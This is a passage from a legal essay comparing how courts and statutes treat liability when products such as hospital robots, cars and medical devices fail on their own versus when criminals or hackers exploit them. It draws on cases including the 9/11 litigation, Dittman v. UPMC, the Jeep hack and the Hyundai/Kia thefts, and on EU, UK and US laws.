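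The defendants also argued that nobody had used a hijacked plane to destroy a building before. Hellerstein replied that they only had to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen, and that a hijacked plane might well crash and kill people on the ground. He contrasted this with a case in which petrol station attendants had failed to make a customer turn off his engine, and the car rolled into someone. The station owed no damages because the rule about engines existed to prevent fires.

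He distinguished the fertiliser cases on the same basis. The airlines and security companies controlled who and what came aboard, whereas fertiliser makers did not control who bought their product or what the buyers did with it. The airlines and security companies also screened passengers because of the risk of hijacking.

The Boeing ruling is even closer to the case of the hospital robot. Victims of two of the crashes said that Boeing had designed cockpit doors that hijackers could get through. Boeing answered that it had no duty to stop people using its planes as weapons and that the terrorists' acts were a superseding cause. Hellerstein allowed negligent design claims to continue, citing many earlier hijacking attempts and terrorists' practice of suicide attacks. He dismissed the strict liability claims over the plane that hit the Pentagon, but only because Virginia does not recognise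 strict liability for products.

None of these defendants had been found liable. Hellerstein had to accept the victims' allegations as true, and he expressly left open whether the airlines and security companies had been careless and whether the terrorists had broken the chain of causation. Jurist's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012) reports that he later ruled that United Airlines owed no duty over the collapse of Tower 7. United could not have been expected to foresee that terrorists would pass its checkpoint in Portland, fly to Boston, pass another airline's screening, hijack that airline's plane and crash it into a tower whose fall would bring down another building. The Second Circuit records that he eventually dismissed the World Trade Center leaseholders' suit over the checkpoints.

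The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) concerned a hack. UPMC, a medical centre in Pittsburgh, required its employees to supply personal and financial details. Someone stole the records of all 62,000 current and former employees and used the information to file false tax returns. The employees said that UPMC had failed to encrypt the data properly, set up adequate firewalls or adequately control who could log in.

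Two lower courts ruled for UPMC. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of similar lawsuits, saw no accepted standard of careful data protection, and noted that UPMC was itself a victim of the crime. The Superior Court agreed. It accepted that data breaches were generally foreseeable, but thought the benefits of electronic records outweighed the risk and that employers should not have to pay for better security when they could not prevent every breach. Judge Musmanno dissented, arguing that a duty can be worth imposing even if it does not prevent all harm.

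The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision. It reasoned that, if the employees' allegations were true, UPMC had itself created the risk by collecting the records and storing them carelessly on computers connected to the internet. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Ruling on Common Law Duty* (2018) explains that the justices saw this as an old duty applied to new facts. They held that the theft was not a superseding cause. Ballard Spahr (2018), another law firm, reports that they thought UPMC should have realised that a cybercriminal might exploit weaknesses in its system.

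The UPMC ruling concerned stored data rather than a manufactured machine, so it does not settle what the robot's maker would owe. But it undermines two of the maker's likely arguments, that hackers are criminals and that no system is perfectly secure. The maker's position also resembles the airlines' more than the fertiliser companies', because its security test exists to keep intruders out and it can often still control the software after the sale.

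### Dividing fault with a criminal

Even if the crime does not end the case, it can reduce what the defendant pays. For example, victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing sued the Port Authority, which owned the buildings. Its security planners had warned in 1985 that someone could leave a car bomb in the public garage and had recommended closing the garage to the public, but the Port Authority kept it open. In 2005, a jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority and 32% on the terrorists.

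Because the Port Authority bore more than half of the fault, New York law would have required it to pay the bombers' 32% of the damages for pain and suffering as well as its own share.

The state's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011 by four votes to three. It held that the Port Authority had acted as a government when it made decisions about public security, and so was immune from liability for them. A private robot maker could not use that defence. The court did not decide that 68% of the blame was too much to put on a careless landlord when the other parties were mass murderers.

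The division surprised many people because the bombers had killed deliberately. Under Alicke's model, jurors might be expected to put most of the fault on the people they hated most. But these jurors had heard that the Port Authority ignored a specific warning from its own staff, and anger about that would also fit the model. One verdict cannot show which explanation is right.

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), the driver who shared fault with Tesla was careless rather than malicious. He was using Autopilot in Florida in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. A federal jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested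 the verdict.

The Port Authority, which shared fault with terrorists, thus received about twice as large a share as Tesla, which shared fault with a distracted driver. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that another party's malice raises a defendant's share. The Tesla driver had a duty to watch the road and admitted he had not done so, while the Port Authority's main task in the garage was to keep people safe from others. Still, the cases are evidence against assuming that a jury will always assign most of the fault to whoever behaved worst.

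Some legal rules don't reduce what a defendant owes when a criminal shares the blame. Under the Third Restatement's volume on apportionment, someone who fails to protect a person from a specific risk of intentional harm owes the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. In the hospital intrusion, this would add the intruder's 50% to the maker's 35%, so the patient could collect up to $85,000 from the maker instead of $35,000. The rule exists because an intruder's guilt could otherwise remove most of the liability for failing to keep intruders out.

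In 1997, Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald*. A gunman had shot a customer in a shop's car park, and the court held that the jury should not divide fault between the careless businesses and the gunman. A state statute has since changed the rule for property owners. Where the older rule still applies, a car maker could owe a larger share after a hacker's attack than after a driver's mistake.

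### Hacked vehicles

When someone hacks a fully self-driving car, there may be no human driver to share the fault. To test the law, Winkelman and colleagues developed scenarios based on real hacks and accidents involving ordinary vehicles. In one, a hacker disables a car and demands a ransom from its owner. In another, a hacker takes over a military officer's car parked on a base and drives it into a jet. Other scenarios involve attackers who manipulate traffic lights to cause collisions, and malware that spreads from a rental car to the rental company's systems and steals customers' card details.

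The researchers expect victims to sue vehicle and software makers, distributors, owners and operators. They conclude that existing law can probably handle small and medium-sized attacks. Knowledge of earlier exploits is a key factor, because a maker that knows attackers have already used a flaw will struggle to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable. They therefore advise manufacturers to track attacks on vehicles and take precautions against similar ones.

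The court rulings suggest how the scenarios might turn out. A maker that left a known flaw in the officer's car could argue that nobody expected a hacker to attack a jet with it. That should not matter under Hellerstein's reasoning, because a collision is the obvious danger when a stranger controls a car. The rental company's customers would have a claim much like that of UPMC's employees, at least in Pennsylvania, though some other states restrict negligence suits over purely financial losses.

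The traffic lights might be judged differently because a public body runs them. Winkelman and colleagues expect state and local governments to have considerable protection from lawsuits while they adapt their roads, though not necessarily for routine work such as maintenance. They think governments will become easier to sue as the technology matures. A court overturned the verdict won by the victims of the garage bombing because of a similar protection.

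A published flaw that nobody is known to have exploited is a harder case. CISA's advisory on the TUG hospital robots, for example, explained to the maker and its customers exactly how an intruder could take control, so an attack soon afterwards would not have been a remote possibility. But a defendant could point out that no criminal had yet exploited the flaw, and a judge who followed the fertiliser cases might agree. Under *Dittman*, however, it should be enough that the maker ought to have realised someone might exploit it.

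### Whether the defence weakens with each attack

If foreseeability decides these cases, each attack should make it harder for defendants to call the next one unforeseeable. Judge Hoeveler agreed with the result in the case against the fertiliser companies, but warned in an opinion separate from Roth's that the decision, like the one about Oklahoma City, rested largely on "a slender and temporal reed", the unforeseeability of the crime. He added that experience and the failure to use available safeguards might in time create new duties for manufacturers.

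Pennsylvania's Superior Court ruled for UPMC in 2017, but Judge Stabile wrote that the balance might tip towards employees as electronic storage of information became more common. The state's Supreme Court imposed a duty to protect employees' data in 2018. Repeated hijackings likewise made it hard for Boeing to argue that nobody could have expected an attack on a cockpit.

Other rulings show why the defence may survive. The Chicago poisonings did not help Elsroth's estate, although they involved the same product and method. The appeals court that ruled on the fertiliser companies read New York law as relieving makers of responsibility for certain alterations, however foreseeable, and said that under New Jersey law foreseeability matters less than fairness. Where a judge holds that a maker has no duty to prevent a crime, further crimes do not create that duty, and courts or legislators would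 have to change the rule.

The outcome also depends heavily on how specific a warning must be to make an attack foreseeable. The Nebraska court dismissed a general awareness that bad people exist. In the Port Authority case, the jury heard that the agency's own staff had described a car bomb in the garage. A software company could receive thousands of reports about attacks every year, most of them about other products. If every report made every later attack foreseeable, courts could no longer use foreseeability to distinguish careless companies from careful ones.

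A maker can also help its defence by responding to repeated attacks. The Chicago poisonings led to a federal packaging rule, and Goettel counted McNeil's compliance with it in the company's favour. A robot maker that patches known flaws and meets the current security standard could make a similar argument, even if it admits that another intrusion was certain.

Under New Jersey's test, foreseeability depends on what the industry could have anticipated when it made the product. This protects the maker of an old robot from blame for attacks that nobody had imagined at the time. The rule made sense for fertiliser, which its makers could not alter once it reached a farm, but it makes less sense for a robot whose software the maker can still update years later, after other hospitals have reported intruders.

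## Statutes that treat the two kinds of failure differently

A maker is usually better off if its product failed under attack than if it failed on its own. Legislatures can change that difference by replacing the rules judges apply to strangers' crimes, and they have moved in different directions. New European law makes it harder for a maker to escape liability by blaming a hacker, while two American statutes protect certain makers because a criminal or terrorist was involved. The table compares how six laws affect the difference.

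| Law | Main rule | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 (2025) | A defendant cannot argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | Widens it slightly in theory |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | The maker of a defective product owes the victim the full loss, even if a hacker helped cause it | Narrows it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Makers must secure digital products and report attacks on them | Narrows it |
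| British vehicle Acts (2018 and 2024) | A self-driving vehicle's insurer pays the victim first | Narrows it for victims, if hacked cars are covered |
| US firearms law, the PLCAA (2005) | Victims of gun crime usually cannot sue the gun's maker | Widens it |
| US SAFETY Act (2002) | Sellers of approved anti-terrorism products have limited liability after an attack | Widens it |

### California removes one defence

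California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. Defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

Suppose the patient in the misread corridor case sues in California. The maker cannot defend itself by arguing that the robot chose its own path and nobody told it to hit her. The hospital cannot use that defense either, because it used the robot. But the maker can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the hospital was at fault.

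In the intrusion case, the maker would argue that an unforeseeable crime caused the injury, or at least that the intruder deserves most of the fault. Neither argument relies on the robot's autonomy, and AB 316 still allows both. The statute therefore removes an excuse for autonomous failures but not for attacks.

This makes little practical difference because, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), no defendant had yet won with the forbidden argument. The committee gave a failed attempt from Canada as an example. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

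The Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored the bill, did not want to wait decades for courts to reject such arguments. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even when it was relevant to foreseeability or another party's fault. The final text expressly protects that evidence. This answers much of their objection but also weakens the law, because a maker barred from claiming that its robot acted alone can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would learn to do.

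An intruder's share of the fault also matters less in California than in some other states. Under a measure voters approved in 1986, each defendant at fault can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The patient's $100,000 loss is entirely economic, so a maker found liable could owe all of it in either case. If the jury added $100,000 for pain and suffering, the maker could owe a total of $170,000 if it bore 70% of the fault for the misread corridor, or $135,000 if it bore 35% of the fault for the intrusion.

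### Europe makes the maker pay in full

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), imposes strict liability for products that are less safe than the public is entitled to expect. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive.

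Under Article 13, the maker's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. In the recitals, which explain a directive's purpose, the European Parliament and Council gave the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the unpatched flaw made the hospital robot defective, the maker would owe the patient the full $100,000, just as it would for a defect that made the robot misread the corridor. The maker could then try to recover some of the money from the intruder or the hospital under national law.

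A court may reduce the maker's liability if the injured person was also at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update. That would rarely affect a hospital patient, who has no control over the robot's software.

The 1985 directive already contained almost the same rule on third parties. The important changes are that software now clearly counts as a product and that makers remain responsible for security after a sale. Under the 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive keeps this defence, except when the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety and the maker could have supplied them.

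If a hospital buys a robot in 2027 and an intruder exploits a newly discovered flaw in 2032, the maker could not avoid liability under the directive merely by showing that the robot met the security standards of 2027, though that might be enough under New Jersey's test. The directive does not require makers to supply updates, but a maker that stops supplying them risks having to pay for the resulting injuries. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

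Liability is harder to assign when a hospital ignores an update. Under Article 13, the hospital's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability. But the recitals exempt the maker from liability for a missing update if the owner failed to install one that was available. The maker might therefore owe the full loss if the robot already had the flaw when sold, but nothing if the flaw emerged later.

The directive also closes most of the gap that Matthias described for learning machines. The European Parliament and Council wrote that a maker who designs a product to be capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. That would cover the maker of the galloping robot pet in Matthias's example.

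### Differences that remain in Europe

Like Ramakrishnan's proposal for American juries, the directive may help victims of malfunctions more than victims of attacks. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes uses that result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which would not describe an intruder's commands.

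The patient in the intrusion case has other ways to obtain a presumption. She could show that the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that the maker withheld evidence it had to disclose. If the case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect was likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

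A successful hack does not itself prove that a product is defective. *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, by Channon and Marson, makes this point about British product law, which grew out of the 1985 directive. A car that lacks the security features of more advanced models is not necessarily defective, because courts weigh safety against cost and convenience. The same reasoning could protect a robot maker whose reasonable security fails against an exceptional attacker.

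Makers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. A maker's own ignorance is therefore no excuse. This defence may be hard to use after an attack, because the attacker discovered the flaw. Individual countries can restrict the defence, and Finland excludes it.

The directive lets people claim only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and the destruction of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses or privacy breaches, so the employees in the UPMC case could not claim under it.

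The argument for making the maker pay in full is that it knows far more about the product than the victim does and can spread the cost across its customers. Full liability is hardest to defend when one flaw affects thousands of machines. The 1985 directive allowed countries to cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, at no less than 70 million European currency units, the forerunner of the euro. The new directive forbids caps, so one attack on many hospitals could bankrupt a careless maker and leave some patients unpaid. Countries may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent makers.

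EU countries must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. With less than four months to go, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for Sweden's proposed law. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, as Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

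A patient in a country that is late in implementing the directive generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, which already includes the old rule on third parties but may lack the new rules on updates and proof.

### Security rules that apply before anyone is hurt

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to protect digital products whether or not an attack has injured anyone. Its main duties apply directly in every member state. From December 2027, products must be sold without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and makers must supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

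The duty to report attacks started earlier, in September 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists it among that quarter's main developments. Makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Act exempts cars and medical devices, which have their own rules, but it would probably cover a robot that only carries medicines.

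These duties could help the patient in the intrusion case win compensation. If the maker broke a security rule intended to prevent such injuries, a court applying the new directive would presume the robot was defective. The reports would also make it harder for the maker to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable.

Supporters can argue that a hospital cannot easily inspect a robot's code, and that regulators should not wait until someone is hurt. Opponents can reply that fixed security duties burden small companies and may encourage makers to do only what the rules require. But under the directive, compliance is a complete defence against liability only if following a legal requirement caused the defect.

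### British insurers and the mass hack

In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay when an insured car causes an accident while "driving itself". The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, often the maker. If the Act covers hacked cars, an injured pedestrian gets the same compensation whether the car hit her because of a software error or because a hacker steered it.

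The Act's wording leaves it uncertain whether hacked cars are covered. A car is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it, and a remote hacker may count as an individual in control. Channon and Marson think the wording appears to exclude hacked cars but argue that courts should interpret it broadly. Ministers said before the Act passed that it would cover hacking, and the Act's purpose was to protect victims. British courts have also long required ordinary motor insurance to protect victims of deliberate harm. In a 1964 case, the Court of Appeal said that a policy must cover even "a murderous use" of a vehicle.

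The difference between attacks and accidents can matter again when the insurer tries to recover its payout from the maker. It must usually prove negligence or a defect, and Channon and Marson expect disputes over whether software sent wirelessly counts as a product under British law. Suppose one car misjudges a crossing and another is hacked. If the insurer can prove that a defect caused the first accident but cannot prove that the hacked car was insecure, it recovers only the first payout.

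The insurer can also recover from an insured owner who failed to install an update that the owner knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. It must still compensate other people hurt in the crash. The owner may have a good counterargument, because a car that can drive itself without an essential update is arguably defective.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensing system under which a company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle's continued safety. The person in the driving seat is immune from most driving charges while the car drives itself. Regulators can penalise the company or suspend its authorisation if the vehicle becomes unsafe, and could do so over a security flaw as well as a driving error. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act does not set up a special fund to cover losses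 from mass hacks.

Insurers worry about such a hack because a single software flaw could affect a whole fleet. If a hacker crashed 2,000 cars with an average loss of £100,000, the total would be £200 million. Channon and Marson report that insurers seem unwilling to cover this risk, even if they might recover the money from the manufacturer. They also fear that making manufacturers bear the whole cost would disrupt innovation.

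One proposal for compensating victims of car hacks would use one of two funds, depending on the cost of the damage rather than the number of cars. For less expensive hacks, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which already compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, would pay from a levy on insurers. For the most expensive, insurers would share the loss through a pool with government support.

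Britain already has similar pools for terrorism and floods. The terrorism pool, Pool Re, covers some damage from cyberattacks, but only to commercial property. If terrorists hacked a car and made it hit a pedestrian and then a warehouse, the pool could help pay for the damage to the warehouse but not for the pedestrian's injuries.

A fund would protect victims, but it could make manufacturers less careful. If every driver's premium pays for hacks while manufacturers pay for malfunctions, manufacturers have less reason to spend money on security. Channon and Marson argue that insurers could preserve the incentive under a fund by recovering money from manufacturers. Insurers would have to prove that the manufacturers were responsible, which is one of the difficulties that led to the proposal.

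### American protection for gun makers

In 2005, after cities and crime victims had sued gun companies, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA). It bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over harm resulting from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of their products.

Under the federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, the owner of a badly designed pistol can sue its maker over the defect if the pistol fires when dropped. But if someone commits a crime by deliberately firing the pistol, the Act treats that person's conduct as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury, and the maker is not liable for the defect. For gun makers, Congress made a fixed rule out of something close to Hart and Honoré's principle that a later person's deliberate harmful act breaks the chain of causation. A judge must apply the rule even if the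 crime was foreseeable.

The rule can apply when nobody meant any harm. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a 13-year-old boy took the magazine out of his father's Beretta and, thinking the pistol was unloaded, shot and killed his friend. The friend's family argued that Beretta should have designed the pistol not to fire without its magazine. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled for Beretta because the boy had deliberately pulled the trigger and his conduct was a crime.

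Supporters argue that a gun used in a murder usually works as designed, and that its maker cannot control every later owner. They also say that elected legislatures, not juries, should decide which guns people may buy. Opponents respond that the law stops courts from considering whether a cheap safety device or more careful selling would have prevented a death. It also leaves many victims with no one to sue except a criminal who cannot pay.

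One exception to this protection lets victims sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a legal cause of the harm. Relatives of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gun makers had helped dealers sell guns illegally.

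The PLCAA does not cover robots. If Congress passed the same rule for them, the hospital robot's maker could still owe the patient damages for harm caused when the robot misread the corridor. But if the intruder's attack was a crime, the maker would owe nothing for it, even if preventing the attack would have cost little.

### American protection for anti-terrorism products

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because it feared companies would not sell anti-terrorism products if lawsuits over one attack could ruin them. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to approve a product or service, such as an airport scanner, a cybersecurity program or a team of guards. If the product or service qualifies, the company's liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry. Victims cannot win punitive damages from the company, and it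 pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

The department can also certify a product after a more demanding review. The seller then has a defence that victims can defeat only by proving that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when giving the department information.

If a certified airport scanner missed a bomb because its maker overlooked a software error, people injured by the bomb would probably recover nothing from the maker, even if they could prove the maker's carelessness. If the same error made the scanner's arm swing into a passenger on an ordinary day, the Act would not apply and the passenger could sue as usual.

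The case for this protection is that a scanner that catches most bombs is better than none, and that the government reviews products before protecting their sellers. One objection is that this review partly replaces the threat of lawsuits. If officials miss a flaw, victims bear much of the loss, and the seller has less reason to keep looking for flaws after approval.

The Act's scope is also uncertain. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert from an MGM hotel in 2017, MGM asked courts to rule that the Act protected it because the concert's security contractor held a certification. Homeland Security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM agreed to settle with the victims for up to $800 million before a court decided whether the Act applied.

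## Products that failed both alone and under attack

Some makers have faced both kinds of failure within a few years, often under the same regulator. Comparing the two episodes shows how officials and judges treated real companies, though the maker's carelessness and the amount of harm are seldom the same in both. In most pairs, people died when the product failed on its own, while the attack was a demonstration by researchers or a theft of data. Hyundai and Kia are the main exception, because thieves who exploited a weakness in their cars caused dozens of deaths.

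### Toyota's pedals and Toyota's computers

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus sped out of control in San Diego and crashed, killing the family of four inside. A dealer had fitted the wrong floor mat, which trapped the accelerator at full throttle, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, had found in 2007 that the design of some models made it more likely that a mat would trap the accelerator. It did not tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and it negotiated a recall that covered 55,000 mats but no vehicles. Employees celebrated avoiding a pedal recall, which might have cost more than $100 million.

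Toyota also hid a separate fault, a plastic part that could make the pedal stick. In October 2009 it cancelled a planned design fix so that NHTSA would not learn of the problem, and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing.

The company recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the US for the two faults. It paid NHTSA more than $66 million in civil penalties, and in March 2014 it agreed to pay another $1.2 billion to have a criminal charge deferred. It had already paid more than $1 billion to settle a class action by owners who said the defects had lowered the value of their cars, though most of those owners had never had a car accelerate by itself.

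The $1.2 billion penalty is a poor measure of how harshly the law treats autonomous failures. Prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud for misleading its customers, not with selling a dangerous pedal, and they could bring the same charge against a company that lied about how easily hackers could control its cars. The dealer's mistake came between Toyota's design and the four deaths, but Toyota still faced the recall and the penalties.

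In 2015, Helene Cahen and another car owner sued Toyota and other manufacturers, alleging that hackers could get into their cars' computers. Like the owners in the acceleration case, they said they had paid too much. A trial judge dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017). The plaintiffs knew of no car hacked "outside of controlled environments", and the court called the danger speculative. The court also found nothing to support the claim of overpayment, such as a recall, falling resale prices or a risk so urgent that owners had stopped driving.

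The plaintiffs lost because they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the concrete injury a federal court requires to hear a case. This rule applies whether or not an attacker is involved. According to the law firm commentary *Pending Appeal May Let Litigation Distort IoT Security Priorities*, the trial judge said courts regularly turn away product suits based only on "an unproven risk of future harm". If Toyota owners had sued over the pedals before anyone reported a problem, they would probably have lost too.

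Still, the rule may delay suits over security flaws longer than suits over mechanical faults. A faulty pedal sticks now and then in ordinary use, and by September 2009 a Toyota employee had listed 39 warranty claims that might involve the fault. A security flaw produces no such claims until somebody exploits it. Owners may therefore find it harder to show that a security flaw is dangerous, even if it is just as likely to eventually kill someone.

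### A Jeep that researchers hacked

In July 2015, *Wired* described how two researchers had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away, through its entertainment system, while one of the magazine's journalists was driving. Two days after the article appeared, the manufacturer, FCA US, filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles. Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, cited a *USA Today* report that the company had acted under government pressure.

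The regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into the recall the next day. Its file, the *ODI Resume* (2015), listed no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only incident on record was the researchers' demonstration.

American law requires a carmaker to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no one has been injured. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) stated that the company had not determined that a defect existed and was acting to protect its customers. It added that the hack had required expert knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. The mobile network had also blocked the hack's long-distance route the day before the company filed the recall.

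The company still repaired nearly 99% of the recalled vehicles (1,397,612 of 1,416,832) by July 2017, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The repair was cheap because owners could install the new software from a USB drive sent by post.

Jeep owners also sued. Their case involved a recall, unlike Cahen, and got much further. A judge certified three class actions covering 220,000 drivers before dismissing them for lack of standing, according to Faegre Drinker's *Theoretical Injury Won't Hack It*. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 because, when the company challenged the owners' claim that they had overpaid, they offered no evidence for it, according to Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022). The company had fixed the flaw for free, and nobody had successfully hacked another vehicle.

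The owners in the acceleration case never had to prove their losses at trial because Toyota settled, so *Flynn* does not show that judges care less about overpayment when the danger comes from hackers.

### Stolen Hyundais and Kias

From 2021, TikTok videos showed how to steal certain Hyundai and Kia cars by pulling off part of the steering column and starting the engine with a USB cable. The cars lacked an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right electronic key. In 2015, only 26% of Hyundai and Kia vehicles sold in the US had one, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' vehicles, according to *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). The companies did fit immobilisers to cars sold in Canada and Mexico, according to *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus* (Dura,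 2025).

Many of the thieves were teenagers who drove fast and badly. In Columbus, Ohio, two 14-year-olds died when they crashed a stolen Hyundai into a warehouse. NHTSA linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths by February 2023. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised* gives a count of 132 crashes, 126 injuries and 44 deaths by October 2023, based on news reports. The consultancy, which was campaigning for a stricter theft standard, thought this count was probably incomplete.

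In April 2023, attorneys general from California and 16 other states asked NHTSA to force a recall. The agency declined that June, saying that the federal theft standard does not require an immobiliser and that the test for compliance does not cover "actions taken by criminal actors" who break open the steering column. It wrote that the risk came from "unsafe use of a motor vehicle by an unauthorized person".

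The Jeep and the stolen cars both involved outsiders, but the response was almost the opposite of what the injuries would suggest.

| | Jeeps and related vehicles, 2015 | Hyundais and Kias, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles affected | About 1.4 million | Nearly 9 million |
| Known deaths | None | At least 8 by NHTSA's count, 44 by press reports |
| What an outsider needed | Expert knowledge and long preparation | Household tools and a minute or two |
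| Response | A safety recall within days | A voluntary service campaign and no recall |

Part of the explanation is legal. The theft standard requires a car to prevent "normal activation" of the engine when the key is out, and an NHTSA spokesperson told Safety Research & Strategies (2023) that the agency could not act more forcefully because the standard does not define that phrase. Almost any car would pass the compliance test, which amounts to sitting in the car without a key and trying to start it.

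The weak standard cannot be the whole explanation, because a car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous defect. The states also argued that the cars had such a defect, which the Arizona Attorney General's Office describes in *Attorney General Mayes Joins States Calling for Recall* as an unreasonable and well-documented risk on the roads. NHTSA's answer depended on the thief's conduct. Safety Research & Strategies objected that the agency had considered hot-wiring before. In a 2004 letter, NHTSA's chief lawyer had accepted one manufacturer's system partly because an immobiliser would stop the engine from starting if someone bypassed the lock.

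A better defence of NHTSA's decision is that a stolen Kia steers and brakes normally. The missing immobiliser let reckless drivers take the car, whereas the Jeep's flaw could have let a stranger interfere with the vehicle while its owner was driving. This difference does not make the thefts less foreseeable, though, and by June 2023 two years of crashes had made the danger to other road users plain.

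Shortly before the theft case, NHTSA had also pursued Hyundai and Kia over a failure that involved no criminal. In November 2020, the companies agreed to penalties totalling $210 million, part of which was deferred or set aside for safety improvements, because NHTSA alleged that they had been too slow to recall 1.6 million vehicles whose engines could fail. Those penalties were for breaking the rules on when to recall a defective car. The thefts had plainly killed people, but NHTSA never decided that the missing immobiliser was a defect.

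Other authorities eventually made the companies do most of what a recall would have required. The companies had begun a voluntary campaign in 2023 with a software update, but it worked only if the driver had locked the doors in a particular way. One man told reporters that thieves had taken his car seven times after the update. In December 2025, the companies settled with 35 attorneys general, agreeing to fit a metal sleeve around the ignition of any eligible car for free, at a cost that could exceed $500 million, and to install immobilisers in all future vehicles sold in the US. They also agreed to pay up to $4.5 million to owners whose cars thieves had damaged and $4.5 million towards the states' costs.

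Keith Ellison, the Minnesota attorney general who led the states, said that prosecuting thieves did not excuse companies whose choices had made theft easy. His argument is close to Rabin's idea of an enabling tort. In its statement about the settlement, Kia emphasised "criminal car theft" and the role of social media in encouraging it.

### Heart devices that could lose power

St. Jude Medical's implanted heart devices had two problems, one in their batteries and one in their security. In October 2016, the company warned doctors that the batteries in some of its defibrillators, which shock a dangerously fast heartbeat back to normal, could run down too early. Clusters of lithium could form inside the battery and cause a short circuit. *Premature Battery Depletion with Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* (2016) reported that the company had found these clusters in 841 returned devices,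 out of 398,740 sold worldwide.

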